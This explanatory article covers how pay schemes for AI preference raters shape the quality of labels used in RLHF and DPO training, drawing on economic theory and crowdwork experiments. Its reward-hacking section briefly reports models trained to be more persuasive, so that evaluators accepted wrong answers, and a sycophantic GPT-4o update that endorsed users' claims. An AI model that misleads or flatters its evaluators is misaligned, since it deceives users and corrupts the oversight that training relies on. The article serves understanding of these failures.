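# How raters' pay can degrade AI training data

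## How paid judgements become training data

Companies that develop AI language models use paid raters, also called annotators or labelers in research papers, to judge what the models write. A rater picks the best of two or more responses to the same request, or scores or corrects a single response. The developer then uses these judgements and corrections to train the model to produce more of what raters favour. Most raters work for a vendor, a company that recruits and pays them and sells their work to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

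Judging well takes time. If a vendor pays by the task, or caps the paid minutes for each task, a rater can earn more by judging less carefully, and worse data may then reach the model. This happens only if the pay scheme changes how the rater works, the hurried work produces worse labels, and those labels affect what the model learns in training. The training step has the best-documented mechanism, and the other two are hard to understand without it.

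### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. It can then write many kinds of response to a request, good and bad. Developers want to train it towards the good ones, but they have no formula for "good". Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on the method, says this is why they ask people to judge responses. He adds in *Preference Data* that it is far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one.

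Suppose the prompt is a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*. The rater sees two poems side by side and marks a choice, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales allow a tie. Before training, developers commonly reduce the mark to A or B, called a preference label, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents the stored record as four items: the prompt, the first response, the second response, and a 0 or 1 for the choice. The record doesn't show whether the rater read both poems.

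The developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. It assigns each response a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If poem A scores 1.5 and poem B scores 0.5, then exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. If a rater picks A, training pushes the two scores slightly further apart, but if the rater picks B, it pushes them together about 2.7 times as hard, because the formula gave that choice a probability of only 27%. The push is equally strong whether the rater chose B after careful thought or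 clicked it by accident.

Preference training proper comes after this. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the model at the start of this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for text resembling what the raters compared. It also stops the model from producing only a few responses that score well.

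The choice of β determines how much a scoring error matters. The exact solution to the problem multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities again add up to one. Take two responses that the starting model was equally likely to write, one of which scores 0.5 higher than the other. With β at 0.5, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely. With β at 0.1, it ends up about 148 times as likely. If the extra half point was a mistake in the reward model, a weak penalty turns it into a large change in behaviour. (Real training only approximates this solution.)

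Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, lets the developer train the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It calculates a response's reward from how much more probable the response has become than it was in the starting model, and puts that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early case in which the whole process is documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, choosing them by a screening test. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had each rater rank four to nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. It trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000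 prompts. In the final tests, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from example answers that the raters had written, but training on the comparisons improved the results further. A second group of raters, whose judgements were not used in training, had similar preferences.

This is good evidence that changing what a model learns from raters changes its behaviour in a way that other people notice. It is not evidence about the effect of pay, because Ouyang and colleagues did not vary what the raters earned or how carefully they worked. They also kept in close touch with the raters, answering questions in a shared chat room, whereas a vendor with tens of thousands of raters works under different conditions.

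Outsiders know much less about current practice. Developers now also use AI judges, models that compare or score responses in place of human raters. Lambert writes that nobody outside knows the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models. He also notes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how it collected the data.

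### Developer, vendor, rater, reviewer

The developer pays the vendor, which pays the raters and the reviewers who check other raters' work. Mercor, one of the vendors, says it pays out more than $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. A funding round in November 2026 valued the company at $20 billion (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026). Its competitor Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

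Developers may not know the people who do this work. According to Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to its models through its human feedback platforms over about eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic requires fair pay and safe working practices of the platforms it uses, but it keeps the detailed standards in its procurement contracts, according to a passage from the system card (a technical report on a model) for Claude Opus 4.8 that appears on the website ConductAtlas. Readers of the system card therefore cannot tell how a rater's earnings depend on speed.

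The developer does see the finished data. In a typical purchase, as Lambert describes it, the developer and vendor first agree on long written instructions full of corner cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The developer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. The vendor depends on the developer to report whether the data is useful, and Lambert warns that this feedback can be slow if the developer has not prepared its training systems in advance.

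Raters see even less of the chain. The Verge and New York Magazine followed one of them, under the pseudonym Katya, in a report also published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Mercor hired her on condition that she install monitoring software on her computer. She wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it once she had finished. Her managers called the developer only "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. A rater in that position has little besides the instructions and the pay to help her decide how much care a task deserves.

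Reviewers check raters' work before it reaches the vendor. In the labelling software that Scale AI's *Add Review Levels* documents, a reviewer can accept, reject or change a task that a rater has completed, and rejected tasks go back to the raters. Some of this checking is now automatic. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes AI agents that check each label against the project's rules, human experts who handle the difficult cases, and a separate assessment of each contributor's skill and integrity. This is the vendor's own account of its product, so it is better evidence that the checks exist than that they work.

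The vendor, then, has the closest view of the rater. It can have the reviewers' verdicts, a record of past work and, where it uses monitoring software, some record of what happened on the screen, but it cannot see how attentive the rater is. Liu and colleagues treat this as a case of what economists call moral hazard, because the rater must make the effort to work carefully, while the company that benefits cannot observe that effort directly.

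### Reward hacking, by people and by models

Reward hacking means scoring well on a rewarded measure without doing what the measure stands for. The term comes from AI research. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective, which nobody can measure, from a proxy, the score that training uses instead. They define reward hacking as training that moves the model towards responses that raise the proxy but do worse on the true objective. They link it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

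Raters can degrade the data without intending to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts neglect of unmeasured qualities as a form of reward hacking, which can happen without a malicious agent. That description fits a tired rater as well as it fits a model. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds its theory of AI systems on a result about employment contracts that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991: workers shift their effort towards the tasks that their employer can measure.

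Reward hacking can happen at two points in the chain from rater to model. One is when a rater games the pay rule. If the vendor counts finished tasks, a rater who glances at the two goldfish poems and clicks on the longer one earns as much as a colleague who read both. Their labels have the same format and will often be identical. Bad labels can also come from raters who aren't gaming the rule. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes, and they do not assume that raters mean to supply poor data.

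Preference training rewards whatever raters choose, and people sometimes choose a response that only looks good, so training can produce a model that misleads its raters. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues in which preference training made models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accepted incorrect responses more often than before. In a public example from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed nearly anything a user said. It warmly encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's own metrics.

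Careful raters can also fall for persuasion or flattery, so neither of these cases depends on hurry. But hurried raters might give the model something simpler to learn, because they may rely on a quick cue such as length or a confident tone. If enough raters rely on the same cue, the reward model will score it highly and preference training will produce more of it.

### Why a careless label is hard to recognise

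A vendor can check a rater's answer to a sum, or label for a photograph of a cat, against the right answer, but there is no right answer when a rater chooses between two poems on the same subject. Liu and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty of preference data, which typically has no true label because two raters may legitimately prefer different responses. Checking the preferred response for mistakes doesn't show whether the rater chose well either. As Lambert notes, the choice means only that one response was better than the other, and both may be wrong.

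Careful raters often disagree with one another. The InstructGPT raters had passed a screening test and had detailed instructions, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an earlier project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 73%. Someone who chooses between two responses by coin flip agrees with a colleague half the time. At these rates, a careful rater would disagree with a colleague about three times in ten comparisons, and a coin-flipper about five times. But by chance alone, a careful rater would disagree five or more times in about one in nine sets of ten, so a vendor that dismissed people on so little evidence would lose many careful raters.

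Developers can rarely identify a careless rater from the trained model, because they pool the labels of many raters before training. If the 40 or so InstructGPT contractors had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the data, and at the scale of Anthropic's platforms one person's share is far smaller. Liu and colleagues add that developers test a model on dozens of metrics, some time after the raters have finished, so the results are a delayed and noisy sign of any one person's effort. The tests may also rely on more paid judgements. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, measured InstructGPT's success mainly by asking raters which responses they preferred.

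## What each way of paying rewards

Some vendors pay raters a piece rate, which is a fixed payment for each completed task, however long it takes. Some of these vendors pay only if the work passes a check. Other vendors pay by the hour. They may also set a task time limit, which is the longest time they will pay for on one task, or add a bonus for volume. Vendors' rules and economic theory show what each scheme rewards, but finding out how raters respond takes experiments.

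Suppose a rater can judge a comparison carefully in 8 minutes or hurriedly in 3. At $2 a comparison, the rater earns $15 an hour by working carefully and $40 by hurrying. The table gives the same rater's hourly earnings under other schemes, assuming another task is always waiting.

| Pay scheme | Careful work | Hurried work |
|---|---|---|
| $2 a comparison | $15.00 | $40.00 |
| $2 for each accepted comparison, if reviewers check them all and reject 10% of careful work and 30% of hurried work | $13.50 | $28.00 |
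| $15 an hour | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $15 an hour, for at most 5 minutes a comparison | $9.38 | $15.00 |
| $15 an hour plus 50 cents a comparison | $18.75 | $25.00 |

Plain hourly pay is the only scheme here that gives no reason to hurry, but it gives no reason to be careful either.

### Paying by the task

The vendor Mindrift pays a set price for each task it approves. It also quotes an hourly figure for each project, based on the effort it expects a task to take, and tells raters that faster workers will earn more than this and slower ones less. In its example, two raters work on a project quoted at $30 an hour, and one finishes ten tasks in an hour while the other finishes three. Mindrift doesn't give the price of a task, but if the quote assumed five tasks an hour, each task would pay $6, and the two raters would earn $60 and $18.

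A faster rater may be better at the job. People differ a good deal in speed, and *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues) treats the unequal hourly earnings that result from flat payments as a problem of fairness. But a piece rate pays the same whether a rater is quick because they are experienced or because they skip half the text.

Piece rates also affect which tasks raters choose. Mercor, in a guide for AI developers, warns that raters on a piece rate look for short, easy tasks and skip the rest. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in image labelling, where a rater might be paid the same to mark one face in a photograph or fourteen. If comparing two long legal memos carefully takes 20 minutes and pays $2, the rater earns $6 an hour. A conscientious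 rater has good reason to leave that task for someone else, and Mindrift, for example, lets raters decline any task without penalty. The finished data could then contain too few hard comparisons, even if every label was made carefully, or its hard comparisons could all come from hurried raters.

### The multitask argument

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Economists had long modelled incentive pay as if a job were a single activity, so that paying more for output simply produced more of it. One of the paper's examples is a factory worker who is paid by the piece and turns out more goods of lower quality. Another is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.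 The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

In their model, a worker divides attention between an activity that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. For a rater, these would be the number of comparisons and the care taken over them. Three assumptions matter:

- Attention costs the worker the same whichever activity it goes to.
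- The worker is content to do a certain amount of work without any extra reward.
- Pay is a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit of measured output.

If the employer pays anything per unit, a worker who considers only pay and effort will spend all their time on quantity and none on care, because every minute moved from care to quantity raises their pay. If the employer pays nothing per unit, the worker gains nothing by favouring quantity and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when work done without care is worthless, the best contract of this kind is a fixed wage with no payment for quantity.

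Usually hurried work is worth something. For the more general case they derive a formula for the best rate of pay on the measured activity, which in simplified notation is:

best rate = (Q − s × K) / (1 + R)

Q is the value to the employer of a little more attention to quantity, and K is the value of a little more attention to care. The variable s is the amount of care lost for each extra unit of attention to quantity. R accounts for risk, and it grows with how random the measurement is and how much the worker dislikes uncertain pay. Suppose Q is 3 and K is 4. If s is 0.5, the top line is 3 − (0.5 × 4) = 1, and some payment for quantity is worthwhile. If s is 0.8, the top line is 3 − (0.8 × 4) = −0.2, and the employer would do best to pay less as output rises, even though output is valuable.

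For a rater, s is probably high, because the way to save time on a comparison is to spend less time reading the responses. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, but a rater's speed and care can't be divided this way because both are part of making the same judgement.

The case for a fixed wage depends heavily on assuming that people will do some work well without extra reward. Liu and colleagues instead assume that even a little care takes effort, and that unmonitored raters will avoid that effort by labelling at random. If they are right, hourly pay alone would remove the reason to hurry but still produce careless labels.

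Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory favours a fixed wage in some cases, but it predicts more performance pay for people who work at home, as most raters do, because the employer can't easily stop them from spending the time on something else. The alternative in their account is to restrict what else workers can do, and some vendors that pay by the hour use monitoring software for roughly that purpose. They also observe that manufacturers that use piece rates tend to check quality carefully, so a piece rate might work for raters too if the checks were good enough.

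### How large a penalty would make care pay

Refusing to pay for bad work is a weak penalty. In the table, hurried work earns about twice as much per hour as careful work, even though reviewers check every comparison and reject 30% of the hurried ones. The rater loses only $2 and three minutes for each rejected comparison. Careful work fails one check in ten, so hurried work would have to fail about two in three to earn the same.

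Checking everything is also expensive. Suppose instead that the vendor audits 5% of tasks, that hurried work fails 30% of audits and careful work 10%, and that each failed audit costs the rater a penalty F. The expected hourly earnings, again as an illustration, are:

careful: 7.5 × (2 − 0.05 × 0.10 × F) = 15 − 0.0375F

hurried: 20 × (2 − 0.05 × 0.30 × F) = 40 − 0.3F

The two are equal when F is about $95, the pay for about 48 tasks. Auditing 20% of tasks would lower this to about $24. If the audits were worse at telling the two kinds of work apart, and hurried work failed only 15% of audits, the figure would rise to about $222.

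Few raters would sign a contract with a $95 fine for a $2 task. Careful raters would have to pay it too, about once every 27 hours, which would cut their earnings from $15 an hour to $11.43. They would lose even more if the audit compared each rater's choice with a colleague's. Given the agreement rates among the InstructGPT raters, careful work might fail 30% of such audits and coin-flipping 50%. The necessary penalty would then be about $65, which would leave a careful rater with less than $8 an hour.

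A vendor can penalise a rater by removing them from the project instead of fining them, because the rater loses whatever the project would still have paid. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters, reserves the right to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason, and to delay payment while it investigates, according to an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

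The threat of removal is stronger when more work is left. Suppose the audits are the same, one failure means removal, and the rater has no other work to go to. With 40 hours left on the project, a careful rater can expect to earn about $311 from it and a hurried one only $133, because the hurried rater will probably be removed within a few hours. With 4 hours left, the careful rater can expect $56 and the hurried one $94. The two strategies earn the same at about 10 hours. If the vendor waited for several failures to avoid losing careful raters, the project would have to be longer for the threat to work.

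Raters often can't tell how long a project will last. Deniz, who evaluated AI for Yandex, had worked on one project for two years when the whole team of 30 learned by email that it was over, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired one screenwriter for a total of seven projects and dismissed her from all of them, as she recounts in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026). Mercor told her that it gives workers as much notice as possible when projects change. A person with that experience has little reason to give up $25 an hour today to protect next month's work, especially if careful raters lose their places about as often as careless ones.

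The next project may also pay less. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that late in 2025 Mercor surprised the people working on a project called Musen by ending it, and offered them near-identical work at $16 an hour instead of $21. Raters have less to lose if they are dismissed from a job at the lower rate. The threat of losing work would remain stronger at the end of a project if the vendor used each rater's accuracy record to decide whom to invite to the next one, and if raters knew and believed this.

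### Hourly pay and the clock

Mercor generally recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. A rater who reads both responses twice earns as much per hour as one who skims, and the developer can change the instructions without renegotiating the price of each task.

Plain hourly pay rewards raters for stretching the work. A slow rater earns as much as a fast one for less effort when tasks are plentiful, and earns more when tasks are scarce. At $15 an hour, a rater with ten comparisons left earns $20 by spending 8 minutes on each, or $30 by spending 12. This wastes the developer's money, but the labels may still be good, so stretching the work is less of a problem for data quality than hurrying.

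Vendors use software to limit how much raters stretch their hours. Under its pay rules, Mercor pays by default for legitimate time recorded by a monitoring program called Insightful. After a person has reviewed the screenshots and activity logs, it may refuse to pay for time when the rater was not working or for garbage submitted without effort. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that the software is also used to catch contractors who have AI do the critique for them. These records can show that a rater left the desk, but they are little help in telling a careful reader from a slow one.

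A task time limit is a more direct remedy, but it brings back the reason to hurry. Suppose a vendor pays $20 an hour for at most 15 minutes per task, so that a rater can earn at most $5 on each one. If a task needs 25 minutes, a rater who does it properly earns $12 an hour, while one who stops at 15 minutes earns $20 an hour. The last ten minutes are unpaid, as they would be under a piece rate of $5 per task.

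Handshake, a careers platform that also recruits raters, uses a limit of this kind. It doesn't pay for time beyond the limit, though the rater must still submit the task. It sets the limit at the average time that similar tasks need, which means that many tasks take longer than the limit. If two tasks need 5 and 25 minutes, for example, the limit is 15 minutes. A careful rater on $20 an hour is paid for 5 minutes on the short task and 15 on the long one. That comes to $6.67 for half an hour's work, or $13.33 an hour. A piece rate of $5 per task would have paid $10 for the pair, because the extra pay on the short task would have made up for the shortfall on the long one.

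Below the limit, the incentive is the same as with plain hourly pay. A rater who stretches the 5-minute task to 15 minutes gets $5 instead of $1.67. The scheme therefore rewards spending about 15 minutes on every task, which is too long for easy comparisons and too short for hard ones. Handshake lets raters correct the recorded time before they submit, so some of the extra time might be recorded but not worked. Mercor adds that a limit discourages raters from taking on complex tasks.

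Some employers pay a lower rate for extra time instead of nothing. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British rater called John, who received less for hours beyond those his company expected. If the ten extra minutes in the example above paid half the normal rate, the careful rater would earn $16 an hour, which is still a loss but a smaller one.

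A vendor can put the same pressure on raters without changing the hourly rate. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that a company with hourly workers may set productivity quotas, as call centres do. A quota of four tasks an hour allows an average of 15 minutes each. Unlike a time limit, it lets a rater save minutes on an easy task and spend them on a hard one. But a rater who misses the quota may lose the job, not just ten minutes' pay.

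Speed rankings have no fixed target. If a vendor regularly drops the slowest tenth of its raters, each rater who speeds up puts the others at greater risk, and last month's pace may now be too slow. Raters may not know the rule, either. Josh Dzieza, in a feature for The Verge excerpted by Longreads, found that making decent money depended partly on moving fast and on satisfying each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Mercor's remedy for slow work under hourly pay is to monitor each rater's time and deal with obvious outliers. This does little harm if it affects only the few who take three times as long as everyone else, but a careful rater who has taken the hardest tasks will also look slow.

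Volume bonuses are a piece rate on top of a wage. In the table, with a bonus of 50 cents a comparison on top of $15 an hour, hurried work earns $6.25 an hour more than careful work, compared with $25 more under the full piece rate, so raters have less reason to hurry but still have some. Mercor suggests such bonuses as a cure for stretching and notes that they may need a quality requirement as well. A bonus with a threshold puts the most pressure on raters who are close to reaching it. If 100 comparisons in a week earn an extra $50, a rater who has done 95 by Friday evening can collect it with five hurried judgements in a quarter of an hour, while someone who has done 40 has no reason to change pace. Some vendors instead pay the bonus for reaching a number of hours, which rewards stretching.

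### What the vendor gains

The vendor's incentives depend on how the developer pays it, which may differ from how the vendor pays its raters. Suppose the developer pays the vendor $5 a comparison and the vendor pays its raters $20 an hour. If a comparison takes 8 minutes, the rater costs $2.67 and the vendor keeps $2.33 for reviewers, overheads and profit. If new instructions lengthen the work to 12 minutes, the rater costs $4 and the vendor keeps $1. The vendor can then ask the developer for a higher price or impose an 8-minute limit. Raters paid by the hour can therefore face the pressure of a piece rate because the vendor is paid by the comparison.

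Mercor argues that this pressure is common. It says that setting a price per task can take weeks, and that the instructions will almost certainly change within a month, making the price wrong again. A vendor on such a contract profits by finding the cheapest raters and doing as little review as it can, and it has a reason to hide from the client how it manages them.

Mercor has a commercial interest in this argument because its guide recommends the kind of contract it sells. Under these "cost-plus" contracts, Mercor agrees the raters' pay with the client and adds a fixed percentage for itself. In the guide, Mercor claims that many leading AI companies have adopted hourly pay, but it gives no measurements of label quality under either scheme. The reasoning does have some independent support. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in which concern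 for quality helps to explain why buyers choose cost-plus contracts.

Mercor admits that cost-plus contracts can tempt a vendor to recommend people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the job requires. It doesn't mention that the vendor also earns more when the work takes longer. If the fee is 30% and raters earn $20 an hour, the vendor makes 80 cents on a comparison that takes 8 minutes and $1.20 on one that takes 12. The vendor may still discourage raters from stretching out the work, in order to keep the client, but the developer can't rely on that and has to watch the hours itself.

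## Experiments on pay, speed and accuracy

Much of the experimental evidence on pay and judgement comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where businesses and researchers paid strangers to do small tasks, often for a few cents each. The experimenters tested whether a pay scheme changed how people worked and whether their labels got worse as a result, but did not train AI models on the labels.

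### Three ways of paying for one task

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared three ways of paying workers to look for planets around distant stars, a task volunteers had already done for free. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims for some hours, and a graph of its brightness shows a small dip. Workers looked at graphs covering about 35 days each and drew a box around every dip they thought a planet had caused. The researchers could check the answers because astronomers had inserted simulated planets into a quarter of the graphs.

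Workers were randomly assigned to be paid per graph, per minute or per box. A banner at the top of the screen showed their rate and running total. Pay never depended on accuracy, and workers could stop at any time.

The researchers needed two attempts to make the three schemes comparable. In a pilot, they based the piece rates on how fast volunteers had worked, but paid workers were much faster. Workers paid per graph earned about $8 an hour and those paid per box about $11, while those paid by time earned $4.80. The researchers then cut the piece rates and reran the experiment with 356 new workers, who examined over 17,000 graphs.

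| Pay | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Precision | Recall | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents a graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | $5.58 |
| 8 cents a minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | $4.80 |
| 1.97 cents a box | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | $4.80 |
| Unpaid volunteers | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | – |

Precision is the share of boxes that contained a simulated planet's dip, and recall is the share of those dips that workers boxed. Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most planets. Workers paid by time spent over 60% longer on each graph, missed fewer planets and had fewer false positives. Workers paid per box drew about 40% more boxes than the others and had the worst precision. On the hardest graphs, workers paid per graph had by far the lowest recall.

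Some of the extra time under hourly pay was idle. The software recorded hourly workers as inactive for 15% of the time, compared with 10% for workers paid per graph. Excluding inactive time, hourly workers still spent much longer on each graph, roughly 29 seconds compared with 19.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. In the pilot, the hourly rate was the same, but hourly workers averaged only 27 seconds a graph, about 10% more than per-graph workers. Mao and colleagues also report no significance test for the five-point gap in precision between hourly and per-graph pay. Their tests do show that hourly workers were more precise than per-box workers on all but the hardest graphs, and that speed differed among the three schemes.

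The better labels also cost more. At 8 cents a minute, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, compared with 3.3 cents under the per-graph rate. A buyer with a fixed budget could therefore have bought 40% more graphs by paying per graph and accepting hastier work.

The researchers set limits on workers because each pay scheme offered an obvious way to earn money for nothing. Workers had to spend at least 5 seconds on each graph, which stopped them from clicking straight through. They could draw at most 8 boxes per graph, and no graph contained more than 6 planet dips. A worker who did nothing for 2 minutes saw a warning, and after 3 minutes the session ended. The table therefore shows how people behaved when the crudest forms of reward hacking were impossible, and a vendor without such limits might see worse behavior.

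### Paying more, and paying for quality

Raising a piece rate doesn't remove the reason to hurry. If the rater in the earlier example got $4 a comparison instead of $2, careful work would earn $30 an hour and hurried work $80, so hurrying would still pay 2.7 times as much.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested higher piece rates in 2009. In one task, described in a Penn Gazette report on a lecture by Watts, people put jumbled pictures from a traffic camera back in order. The pictures were taken 2 seconds apart, so slow traffic made the job hard. Rates ranged from 1 cent to 10 cents. People who earned more per task did more tasks but were no more accurate. When asked afterwards what the work was worth, workers named sums above what they had earned, and the better-paid workers named higher sums. They may have come to see whatever they earned as the going rate, which would explain why the extra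 money didn't motivate them to take more care.

The same researchers found that the form of payment mattered more than the amount. Workers who were paid only after finishing a whole bundle of tasks did better work for less money than workers paid an ordinary piece rate.

Workers who hurry risk losing a bonus for quality. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid people 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. They randomly assigned 1,000 workers to six groups. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They caught an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus, or 6.5% of the total. But workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also caught 1.3 more. The advantage of the quality bonus was that it cost less, with total pay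 averaging 97 cents a worker instead of $1.50.

The details of the bonus mattered in follow-up experiments:

- A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Across the amounts tested, each extra dollar went with another 1.4 mistakes found.
- A target of 25% of the mistakes that others found worked about as well as 75%, but a target of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up.
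- Workers whose target was "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those whose target was 25%, although a quarter of 20 is 5. The second group didn't know how many mistakes there were and may have aimed higher to be safe.

Small bonuses have weak effects, which may explain some earlier disappointing results. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 incentive schemes and found little difference between most of them, but the quality bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. The paper singles out one exception, a scheme that paid workers for anticipating their peers' answers.

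Once a bonus is large enough to notice, making it larger may achieve little. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, gave workers two tasks in a row and offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good work on each, on top of 1 cent of basic pay. In one version, workers had to find five differences between two pictures. When the bonus stayed the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on quality or time spent, but changing it between tasks did matter. The number of differences found fell by 0.62 more from the first task to the second among workers whose bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 than among workers offered 4 cents both times. Both groups were offered the same bonus for the second task and differed only in what they had been offered for the first. If raters react the same way, moving them to nearly identical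 work at a lower rate could harm the labels, even if new recruits would have been satisfied with that rate.

Very high pay may even make work worse. In 2012, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from an IQ test and found that performance did not simply rise with pay, since paying too much affected it as well as paying too little. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, offer one explanation from a survey with 148 usable responses. One worker wrote that "extremely high pay rates cause rushing", because people try to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them all. On this account, higher pay makes workers hurry by increasing competition for a limited pool of tasks. The same could happen to a vendor's raters if they share a queue that often runs out of tasks.

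One worker's comment shows that the problem can arise, but not how common it is. Of the respondents, 73% said a bonus would make them try harder, though some added that they had to trust the employer to pay it. Huang and colleagues also learned that a minimum response time, like the 5 seconds in the planet experiment, often leads workers to do something else until the time is up.

### Why the findings conflict

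Trying harder improves some kinds of work much more than others. Ho and colleagues repeated their experiment with two transcription tasks. In the first, 220 workers typed out two handwritten passages, and a $1 bonus made no significant difference. Workers without the bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little room to improve. In the second, 400 workers transcribed ten short clips of people with strong accents. Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, so there was plenty of room to improve, but none of the bonuses, which were set at three different targets, helped. The workers had probably heard as much as they could. People who spent longer on proofreading also did better, but those who spent longer on transcription did not.

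Ho and colleagues call work like proofreading "effort-responsive". They advise employers to run a small trial at a flat rate and check whether workers who take longer produce better results. If not, a quality bonus is probably a waste of money. Whether comparing AI responses is effort-responsive must depend on the responses. A rater who reads two legal memos to the end may find a false citation on the last page of one, but rereading two short poems might not change the rater's judgment.

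Workers on Mechanical Turk had a reason to be careful even on a flat fee, because an employer could refuse to pay for a task. A refusal also lowered the worker's approval rating, which many employers used to decide who could take their tasks. To measure the effect of this threat, Ho and colleagues told some workers that they would get their 50 cents as long as they found a single mistake. Those workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers who were told nothing about acceptance.

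In the planet experiment, too, a substantial share of workers stopped early because they worried about the quality of their work. Some feared a rejection, and others wanted to give the employer good data. Mao and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the assumption that workers maximise their immediate earnings, and that the same people might behave differently for an employer with loose controls.

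Ho and colleagues put the expectation of rejection into a formula for the worker's net gain from work of quality q:

gain = p × P(base pay | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the effort needed to reach quality q, expressed in money. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose there is no bonus, and a worker who would want at least 15 cents to take extra care thinks it would raise the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. If the task pays 50 cents, extra care raises expected pay by 7.5 cents, so the worker won't bother. If it pays $1.50, the gain is 22.5 cents, and the worker will take the extra care. If the work is certain to be accepted even without extra care, taking more care adds nothing to expected pay, whatever the rate.

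This would explain why the unconditional dollar improved the proofreading. It could also explain why higher pay did not improve accuracy in Mason and Watts's study, where the instructions may have given workers a clearer idea of what work would be accepted. Workers who know their work is good enough gain nothing by improving it. Raters who have learned that reviewers accept nearly everything would be in much the same position as the workers with guaranteed pay.

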